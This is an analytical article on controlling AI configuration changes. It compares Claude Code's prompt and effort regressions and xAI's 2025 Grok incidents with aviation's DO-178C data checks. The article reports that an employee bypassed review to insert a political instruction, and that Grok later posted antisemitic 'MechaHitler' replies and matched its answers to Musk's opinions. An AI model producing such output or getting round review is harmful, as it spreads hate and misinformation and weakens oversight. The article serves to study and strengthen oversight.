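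One Reddit user claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. InfoQ treats this as confirmed, but the words the user quoted were "short and concise", not the 25-word limit. Those words may have come from a different instruction, so the claim is poor evidence that Anthropic failed to make the change.

When engineers gave Anthropic's code review tool the faulty changes and the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the clearing bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This gave Anthropic reason to expect better code review, but the engineers already knew which changes to examine, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the tool raises on sound code.

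By October, Claude was writing about 90 percent of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team said that nobody had the whole program in mind and that they still lacked one of the controls they wanted. The clearing bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context handling, the API and the model's reasoning, and someone who understands only one of these could easily miss a fault like that.

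The software also changes quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists about 130 releases between 20 April, when the last of the three fixes went out, and 18 September, nearly one a day. If engineers watch a risky change for a week, roughly six more releases will reach users, so the engineers would learn little about the change by comparing this week's complaints with last week's. They can still isolate its effect by giving it to only some of the users on the same release.

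## Grok in 2025: edits to a system prompt

The 25-word limit made Claude Code perform slightly worse. In 2025, changes to the instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did more serious damage, partly because Grok answers in public. Anyone on Musk's social network X can mention @grok in a post, and the bot replies in the thread. People can also use Grok privately, and businesses can use the model without the public bot's instructions.

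| | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | An instruction on a political topic, which xAI did not publish | A code update added old instructions to the prompt |
| Who made the change | An unnamed employee who bypassed review | xAI did not name anyone |
| Start, Pacific time | 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. | 7 July, about 11 p.m. |
| Time live | Less than a day | About 16 hours |
| Who noticed | X users | X users and xAI's staff |
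| How xAI reversed it | Restored the earlier prompt | Switched off the bot and deleted the instructions |

### The South Africa replies

xAI had a warning in February. X users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Fortune (2025) reported. They could find it because xAI left its prompts open to users, and the company removed the line once they objected. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, but he thought the system was "working as it should". That was generous. Openness had exposed the line after it went live, but nothing had stopped one person from changing the instructions for everybody.

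It happened again on May 14, when for several hours Grok brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball players or a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that Grok's replies contained nearly identical points whatever the question, so someone had probably "hard-coded" them.

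xAI's explanation came late the next day. It said an employee had "circumvented" code review to make the bot give a specific response on a political topic. The company never published the instruction. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, got Grok to recite what it called its prompt, according to Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* The alleged text told Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated".

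Those words would explain the dog show reply, but they are weak evidence. Models often invent such instructions, and Grok was also citing posts and news reports about its own odd behaviour, so it could have pieced together a plausible instruction from them. The wording matters for judging the employee. Golbeck assumed that the topic came up more often than the instruction's author intended, but if the recited text is genuine, the author had asked for it to come up that often.

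xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to prevent employees from changing them without review. It also promised constant monitoring, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler.

### The July update

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Two days later, the company added lines to the public prompt, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, a report from The Verge. These lines instructed Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated.

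xAI eventually blamed a change made the following night. In its statement of 12 July, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, the company said that engineers had updated code "upstream" of the public bot. The update unexpectedly added deprecated instructions, which xAI had meant to retire. By the next morning, Grok was posting antisemitic replies, and it later called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m.

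Its engineers then ran ablations on the added instructions, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code's prompt, and blamed three:

- Grok should tell it like it is, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the response engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

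xAI deleted the added instructions, rewrote the system that had inserted them and tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had caused trouble.

### How ordinary sentences produced extreme replies

A new line in a system prompt applies to every conversation from the moment it goes live. Its effect depends on the model and on the rest of the prompt. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told CNN that added words sometimes have very little effect and sometimes push a model "over a tipping point".

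The second instruction shows how this can happen, because matching the tone of a post means writing a chatty reply to a chatty post about football and a hateful reply to a hateful post. The other two make a refusal less likely, because a refusal is rarely blunt or engaging. Once Grok has posted something hateful, that post is also part of the thread and affects the tone of its next reply. xAI found that the instructions had reinforced hate speech already present in a thread.

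A reviewer reading these sentences would probably picture ordinary posts and see reasonable advice for a social media bot. Reading a few sample replies might not reveal the problem either. Suppose an instruction leads to a hateful reply once in 200 attempts. Someone who reads 20 random replies has a 90 percent chance of seeing no hateful ones, but a bot that writes 100,000 replies a day will post about 500. Testing the prompt on hostile threads, where the fault is common, would work better. xAI did this after the incident, using the threads that had gone wrong.

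### Why the controls from May did not prevent July

Publication failed because the published prompt was incomplete. Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the instruction about offending people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Some of the old text had been public, including an added line about being "extremely skeptical" that was on GitHub in May. But xAI updated the public files by hand. Willison called this "clearly not adequate" and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Automatic publication would help only if it included the final text sent to the model, with anything other code had added.

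The published lines may have led the public to suspect the wrong cause. Users were already complaining about the new lines on the morning of 8 July, when *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covered the dispute about seven hours before the shutdown. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Four days later, the company blamed other lines in its analysis, and by 15 July a version of the removed one was back. Publication let outsiders raise the alarm, but they could not stop the bot or test their suspicion on it.

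xAI had promised to review edits to the prompt, but the July change was to code that assembled the prompt. An engineer could have followed the new rule and still unknowingly changed Grok's instructions. The Shuttle's control board approved individual values, and other people compared the finished load with those approved values. xAI did not describe any such comparison.

xAI did have a testing routine. Before connecting a new model to the public bot, it tested the model alone and then tested the whole system, including how the prompt worked with the kinds of people who post on X. The statement does not mention whether the update of 7 July went through these tests. If a new model was what triggered them, a code change around the same model could have missed them entirely.

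Monitoring caught the problem, but slowly. The update went live late in the evening in California, and xAI says it noticed the bad replies the next morning. It then left the bot running until the afternoon while it investigated. That is a long time for a bot that posts in public, because people can copy a reply before anyone deletes it. Switching the bot off at the first clear example of Nazi praise would have done xAI little harm compared with leaving it on.

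### The prompt or the training?

Several people doubted that a few sentences could have caused Grok's behavior. The blogger Zvi, in *No, Grok, No*, wrote that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and suspected fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. Zvi wrote this before xAI revealed the other instructions, so the objection does not directly address xAI's account. It is still a good reason to consider the weights, because if the same sentence is harmless in one model and dangerous in another, the sentence can't be the whole cause.

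Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly launched its next model, Grok 4, and thought a real fix would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". On the same day, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reported. He had also blamed the bot for being too compliant with users.

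The timing also casts doubt on xAI's account. Zvi quotes a reply from the holiday weekend, before the code update, in which Grok wrote that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and influence its content with progressive ideologies. This was milder than the posts of 8 July, but the deprecated instructions can't explain it if they arrived only on the night of 7 July. Other prompt changes might explain it. An observer Zvi quotes noticed that xAI had recently removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X and web search results.

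In May, a few days after the South Africa replies, Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll. xAI did not clarify whether the unauthorized edit was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company had already restored the earlier prompt by then.

The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, repeating them with system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok's answer did not pick a side, but with the 6 July prompt, it associated the left with more violent incidents. By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. Its answers on social issues such as abortion still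 leaned left with every prompt.

The Times's results are good evidence that prompts alone can shift a model's politics substantially, within limits set by the weights. They are weaker evidence about the cause of the Nazi posts, because the Times asked survey questions rather than testing replies in hostile threads. If the Times relied on the published prompts, it also never tested the instructions that xAI blamed.

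The added instructions were probably the main trigger on 8 July. Users reported that the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public one did not, and training can't easily explain that difference if both ran on the same weights. But xAI went too far in calling the cause independent of the model. The instructions told Grok to be blunt and match the tone of posts, but the antisemitic tropes came from its training. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thought that instructions and training had both likely contributed. Outsiders had neither the weights nor the complete prompt, so xAI could have strengthened its case by publishing the results of its experiments with the instructions removed.

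Strange behaviour across unrelated conversations doesn't prove that a prompt is the cause. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which became noticeable when the company tested GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI traced the habit to rewards used to train a "Nerdy" personality, so the fault was in the weights.

### More prompt edits, and who publishes them

Grok 4 came out on 9 July and soon needed corrections too. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions to match its answer to them. xAI changed the prompts again and posted the details on GitHub (announcement quoted in Willison, 2025). The surname problem shows how hard it is to test a prompt once and for all when the model can search the web, because its input can then include the previous week's news.

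xAI was still more open than most of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that November that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic published those for its Claude apps, though without the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. The institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of Grok's prompts. That describes the policy fairly, but in July the full text in the repository was not the full text in use.

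In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta had welcomed the publication of Grok's prompts in May but warned that it might be "transparency theater". DiResta wanted companies to keep a public record of each version of a prompt and to disclose when they change a model's behaviour through further training. The second demand matters because a company that publishes only its prompts can still make a controversial change in the weights, where outsiders cannot read it.

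## Which checks on mission data can be applied to AI settings

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, includes a rule for when engineers may check data separately from the program that uses them. The US standards organization RTCA published the standard as *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011). The rule covers *parameter data items*, such as databases and configuration tables, which change what the software does without changing its code. Mission data have nearly the same definition, except that a parameter data item often stays with one aircraft or engine for years. For AI, the rule bears on whether a company that edits a system prompt or another setting can check the edit alone or has to test the model again.

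### When engineers may check data apart from code

DO-178C allows separate checking only if all of these conditions hold:

- Tests have shown that the code correctly handles every data file with the defined structure and attributes, such as the type and limits of each value.
- The code is also robust against files that break those definitions.
- Engineers can verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce.
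- The project's records allow engineers to manage the data separately.

Otherwise, engineers should verify the code and the data together.

Data that qualify for separate checking must still meet two objectives, which *FTP1034* (2022) explains. It is a topic paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group run by RTCA and its European counterpart. First, the file must contain everything the requirements define and nothing else, and each value must be correct and consistent with the others. Second, there must be evidence that the checking covered every element. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the standard, points out that a value must be correct, not only in range.

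In practice, developers can't test every permitted file. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) gives the example of an engine controller that measures air pressure to calculate fuel flow. Sensor errors could make the engine flame out, so the factory calibrates each sensor and loads a table of corrections. There could be thousands of different tables. The developers specify the table's size and range of values and test the program with one or a few examples. The factory then checks each real table when it tests the finished controller. Aviation therefore also relies on some extrapolation, but within stated limits and for a program that behaves predictably between the tested points.

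Part 6 of ISO 26262, an international vehicle safety standard, sets requirements for configurable software. *Renesas Functional Safety Support for Automotive (3)* (Guo, 2021) describes two options for suppliers. A supplier can verify the software with the customer's exact configuration, or verify it over a range of permitted configurations and then show that the customer's configuration is within that range. The railway standard EN 50128 requires the same degree of assurance for configuration data as for the software it configures, according to AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128*.

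### Does a language model meet the conditions?

The checks on mission data apply fairly well to temperature. The sampling code only divides scores by this number, and it can reject a negative value or a word. Results can also be interpolated between tested temperatures, by an argument much like IBM's about polynomial coefficients. Each token's probability varies smoothly with temperature, so the probability of any complete answer does too, and good results at 0.6 and 0.8 are decent evidence about 0.7. The evidence is weaker for long answers because small changes multiply. If a new temperature makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 0.1 percent less likely, the probability of that exact answer falls by 63 percent, although other correct answers may become more likely.

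Reasoning effort has only a few levels, so a company can test them all. It shouldn't estimate one level's performance from the levels on either side, because more reasoning doesn't always help. On one ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-6 Astra did much worse at low effort than with no reasoning.

Neither setting meets the condition that engineers can verify *all* the resulting behaviour, because users can type anything into a model, unlike the known set of sensors that a flight program reads. Testers can only estimate from a sample of requests how often the model does well.

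A system prompt fails more clearly. Any text up to the length limit has a valid structure, so the software has no basis for rejecting a bad prompt. There is also no useful sense in which one prompt lies between two others. Changing "always" to "never" can reverse the model's behaviour, so good results with one prompt don't guarantee good results with a similar one. A prompt easily meets only the condition about records, because a company can keep it in its own file with a version number and history.

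By DO-178C's logic, a company should therefore test a system prompt together with the weights, and repeat the test when either changes. *DO-178C-based parameter data item airworthiness certification strategy* (Zhong, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a certification project that followed this policy even for simple data, the storage capacity of a flight recorder. The developers planned to retest the program and the data together after every change to the data, even if the change could not affect how the program used them. This took more work, but nobody had to judge which changes were harmless. The policy suits prompts better than storage sizes, because people are poor at predicting which sentences in a prompt matter.

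A company can reduce the problem by writing most of a prompt as fixed text with a few restricted slots. If one slot sets the answer's language and permits 20 options, testers can try all 20, and the software can reject anything else. The slot is then much like a parameter data item, and only changes to the fixed text need the full set of tests.

### The flight checks compared

| Check | Numerical settings | System prompt |
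|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Transfers | Transfers |
| Approval before use | Transfers | Prevents unauthorized edits but is a poor test of quality |
| Comparing running settings with approved ones | Transfers | Transfers if it covers the final text |
| Range limits | Transfer | Cover only features such as length |
| Independent rebuild | Works for serving software, not for choosing a value | Works for assembling the text, not for writing it |
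| Testing as flown | Covers a sample of uses | Covers a sample of uses |
| Envelope certified in advance | Works for tested ranges and levels | Mostly fails |
| Following up anomalies | Transfers | Transfers |

An owner should be able to explain why a setting has its present value. For a line in a prompt, the owner should record the problem it solves, the model it was written for and the evidence that would justify removing it. Otherwise old instructions can accumulate, much as the Titan IV kept a filter it no longer needed. Ownership is harder to assign when one company builds a product on another's model. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives the example of an aircraft manufacturer whose procedure requires a plan dividing responsibility for the data between the manufacturer and its equipment supplier. AI companies could similarly agree on who retests a product when the model's developer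 changes the serving software.

Requiring approval can stop one employee from rewriting a chatbot's instructions alone, provided it covers every route by which text can reach the model. It is less useful for predicting the text's effects. An engineer who knows how much propellant a Shuttle will burn can calculate that a mass is too high, but nobody can calculate that a 25-word limit will make a model worse at programming. Approvers should therefore see test results as well as the proposed text.

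Comparing running settings with approved ones is probably the best bargain. It could work like this:

1. When someone approves a configuration, software stores the complete prompt and settings and calculates a checksum.
2. Just before a request reaches the model, the server calculates a checksum from the prompt and settings it is about to use. It first replaces parts that legitimately vary, such as the date, with fixed markers.
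3. If the two differ, the server raises an alarm or falls back to the approved version.

The comparison has to run after all the code that assembles the prompt. There, it would have flagged the old instructions that a code update added to Grok's prompt in July 2025. It also enforces DO-178C's rule that a data file contain nothing extra. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the US aviation regulator's engineers, adds that each separate data file needs its own identification and that developers must be able to regenerate it from their archive. Both are easy to do with text files. But the comparison would not have caught Claude Code's medium effort setting or its word limit, because both matched what Anthropic had approved.

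Comparison with an approved copy would also have missed the bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning, because each conversation is new and has no such copy. A consistency rule could have caught it. For example, if the model's input on one turn includes reasoning from after the user's return, the input on the next turn should include it too, unless the software has deliberately shortened the conversation. A program can check this on every turn without judging the quality of the answers.

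Range limits are useful for numbers, but an in-range error can still be dangerous, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software notes about the data that adapt a flight control system to an individual aircraft. The manufacturer's procedure also checks for incompatible combinations and keeps a matrix of which data files suit which equipment. A similar matrix of instructions and models would have prevented the word limit written for Opus 4.7 from being applied to the older models. In April, Anthropic responded by adding guidance on this to CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude reads when it works on the code. That is weaker than a matrix enforced by software, because it relies on a model following another free-text instruction. The separate prompts that Claude Code's team described in July are a better safeguard.

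Boeing could check a Shuttle's propellant mass by recalculating it because there was a right answer. That check doesn't work for sampling temperature, which no formula can determine, or for prompts, since two good writers will produce different ones from the same requirements. Instead, one group can write the prompt while another, without seeing it, writes tests from the same requirements. Neither group would catch a mistake in the requirements.

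Rebuilding works better for serving software. Engineers can run the same weights on a second implementation, give both the same text, and compare the next token's probabilities and the tokens that remain after top-k and top-p filtering. Rounding will cause small differences, so the engineers need to set a tolerance, as the two teams that simulated the Shuttle's ascent did. Comparing before a token is randomly chosen avoids the randomness that makes finished answers hard to compare. This check could have exposed the top-k bug on Anthropic's servers if the engineers had used the batch sizes that triggered it.

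Testing an AI as flown means testing the public build with its real prompt, effort level, harness and type of server. A company can reproduce all of these exactly, whereas NASA had to simulate most of the vehicle. But the company can't reproduce everything users will do, because an assistant faces conversations that nobody has had yet, while a Shuttle mission had one planned ascent and a limited set of aborts. Testers should therefore include many awkward cases, such as sessions resumed after a day or threads full of abuse, rather than rely on a random sample of ordinary requests.

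The certified envelope is the hardest check to apply to AI settings. The Shuttle's engineers could change steering tables on launch day because they had already studied the range of flights that could result and could measure whether a new flight was inside it. Nobody has a measure of distance between prompts that reliably predicts a difference in behaviour. A company can set limits on the behaviour instead, for example that a new prompt must not reduce the share of tasks solved by more than one percentage point. This is a clear standard, but the company has to test each new prompt against it, so it loses the main benefit of an envelope, which was to make most testing on launch day unnecessary.

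The practice of following up anomalies can be applied to AI settings with little change. A sensible rule is to keep each report open until the explanation accounts for the size and timing of the effect. On the Titan IV, the new filter constants explained why the roll rate had changed but not why it had almost vanished. Following up is difficult for AI companies because they receive many complaints, which are often mistaken. If they recorded the software version, effort level, server type and session age with each complaint, engineers could look for groups with unusually many problems. This would have helped with Claude Code, where each fault affected a different set of users.

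### What it costs to test one change

Suppose a model completes 80 percent of its tasks, and a new prompt lowers this to 77 percent. To detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, testers need about this many independent trials of each version:

*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.960 limits false alarms to 5 percent when the versions are equally good, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall when it is real. Here, *n* = 7.85 × 0.3371 / 0.0009, or about 2,940 trials per version and 5,880 in all. With about 1,400 per version, the test would miss the fall roughly half the time.

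The cost depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Success rate after the change, percent | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 60 | 80 |
| 70 | 290 |
| 77 | 2,940 |
| 79 | 25,600 |

The trials have to be independent. Running 100 tasks about 30 times each gives a precise result for those 100 tasks, but that result is much weaker evidence about the tasks users bring.

*Paired tests*, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, can require fewer tasks. Only tasks on which the versions' results differ help show which version is better. Suppose the new prompt fails 6 percent of tasks that the old one completed, and completes 3 percent that the old one failed. The net fall is still three points, but about 780 tasks are enough to detect it. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed if the versions' results on a task are unrelated. Random sampling of the model's outputs weakens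 the relation, because the same version can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

A large company can manage this many trials. If each takes ten minutes, 5,880 trials take about 41 days on one machine but ten hours on 100 machines. The test still misses one real three-point fall in five and raises a false alarm for one harmless change in 20.

Combinations are a bigger problem, because ten on/off settings give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them, and testing each one 2,940 times would take about three million trials. Guo describes the same exponential growth in car software. One response there is *N-wise testing*, which covers every combination of any *N* settings rather than every combination of all the settings. For pairs, six well-chosen configurations are enough to include all four on/off combinations of any two of the ten settings.

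But this method suits bugs that appear whenever two particular settings are combined. To detect a small loss of quality, it is better to choose all ten settings at random for each trial. Each setting will then be on in about half of the 5,880 trials, so the same trials can measure each setting's average effect. However, ten comparisons at the 5 percent level carry about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A setting's average effect may also differ from its effect in the one combination that customers use, so the company should test that combination directly as well.

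Showing that a harm is rare takes many trials. If a coding assistant runs 3,000 tasks without wrongly deleting a file, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it does so less than about once in 1,000 tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tasks without a wrongful deletion. For rare harms like this, requiring a person to confirm every deletion makes more sense than relying on tests of the prompt.

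### Practice and rules in 2025 and 2026

The controls Anthropic announced after Claude Code's problems are among the closest to flight practice of any that companies have described. Running a broad set of evaluations for each model after every prompt change fits DO-178C's rule for data that can't be checked alone. Removing each prompt line in turn to measure its effect resembles the requirement that checking cover every element of a data file, but this method can miss lines that overlap. If two lines both tell a model to be brief, removing either one may change very little, even though the pair does real harm. Anthropic saw a combined effect in practice when it found that the word limit hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

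Gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release, use real requests, so they cover situations that testers didn't think of. They work best if the company randomly assigns users to the old and new versions. A busy product can quickly collect 2,940 sessions per version, but engineers still need a measure of success, and users seldom report whether an answer was right. Any fault also affects the people in the trial.

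Keeping versions of a prompt is easy, but the published versions can be incomplete, as Grok's were in July 2025. A complete label for a coding assistant would name the model, the software version, the prompt version and the effort level.

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card* that describes its tests and risks. A card can list the effort level and tools used for each score, but it describes the settings on one date. Claude Code's default effort changed within weeks of Opus 4.6's release, so test results from February 2026 would not have described what most users were getting a month later.

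The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Its safety chapter calls for evaluation throughout a model's life, not only at release, and stresses continuous assessment of whether safeguards are effective. Developers also submit a report on the model before release and update it as the risks change, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code's transparency chapter commits developers to keeping their documentation up to date and giving relevant information to companies that build products on their models.

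These duties would probably not have applied to most of the changes to Claude Code's settings. The safety chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers, and it covers the models rather than the AI systems built from them. Its principle of contextual risk assessment means a developer can't ignore the surrounding software altogether. But a lower effort level or a clumsy instruction can make a product worse for thousands of people without creating a systemic risk. The code therefore gives developers a reason to recheck safety after an important change, but it isn't a general system for controlling settings.

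Outside evaluators often test something other than the product, as ARC Prize does when it uses its own harnesses. Such tests are useful for comparing models but can miss faults in the product. The Claude Code faults did not affect the API, so an evaluator who tested the same models there in March 2026 would have found nothing wrong. To assess a product, evaluators need the public version, the final assembled prompt and notice of later changes. Without the prompt, they can still detect a change in behaviour, as Moonshot does when it tests other companies' servers, but will have trouble finding its cause.

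### The case for lighter control

There are good reasons to check chatbot settings less strictly than Shuttle data. A company can restore an old prompt in minutes, while a rocket launched with a wrong constant can't return to the pad. A bad answer also usually does far less harm than a bad launch. Testing an improvement before release leaves users with the existing faults in the meantime. CENELEC's *Cross-functional Software Standard for Railways* (2022), a draft standard, acknowledges a similar conflict between fixing security flaws quickly and fully testing and approving safety-related software before any update.

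Whether to delay an update for testing depends largely on how quickly the company would notice a fault. Suppose an update would prevent 1,000 bad sessions a day but has a 5 percent chance of containing a fault that spoils 10,000 sessions a day. If engineers would notice and reverse the fault within a day, releasing the update immediately risks 0.05 × 10,000, or 500, bad sessions on average. A day's delay would allow 1,000, so even a perfect test would not justify it. If engineers took 34 days, as long as Claude Code's lower effort setting stayed in place, the expected loss would be 17,000 bad sessions, and a perfect test would justify a delay of up to 17 days.

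Quick reversal is therefore a good safeguard only against faults that people detect quickly, which are often obvious ones such as a chatbot praising Hitler. A small fall in quality or a fault that affects only resumed sessions can last for weeks, so testing before release is more useful for these.

Restoring the old prompt prevents further mistakes but can't undo what an AI agent has already done. The agent may have deleted files, sent messages, made payments or added faulty code that other people then built on. A single edit can also reach every user at once, so even a small harm per conversation can add up to a large one. Releasing the change to 1 percent of users first limits the total harm and takes little effort.

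Aviation grades software by how much harm a failure could do, from level A, the most serious, down through level D. Level D requires a correct and complete data file. At levels A to C, developers must also show that their checks covered every element of the file, and at levels A and B this work must be done independently, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. Zhong and colleagues explain that data usually take the level of the software that uses them, unless a safety analysis justifies another.

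AI companies could grade their settings in the same way, by the worst thing the product can do. The settings for a shop's chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours might need an owner, a checksum and a short trial. An agent that pays invoices should have independent tests of each prompt change and a gradual release. Reducing the agent's powers would lower its grade. If it can only prepare payments for a person to approve, a bad prompt can do less damage, and the company can reasonably change the prompt more often.

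Some of aviation's rules would still be too strict for AI settings. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, airlines may change data freely only if the change has no adverse effect on safety, operational capabilities or the crew's workload. Reasoning effort would fail that test, since lowering it can make a model less capable. But it is useful to let people choose between a fast answer and a careful one, and most can judge the trade-off for their own work. The company is still responsible for the default, because most Claude Code users never changed it.
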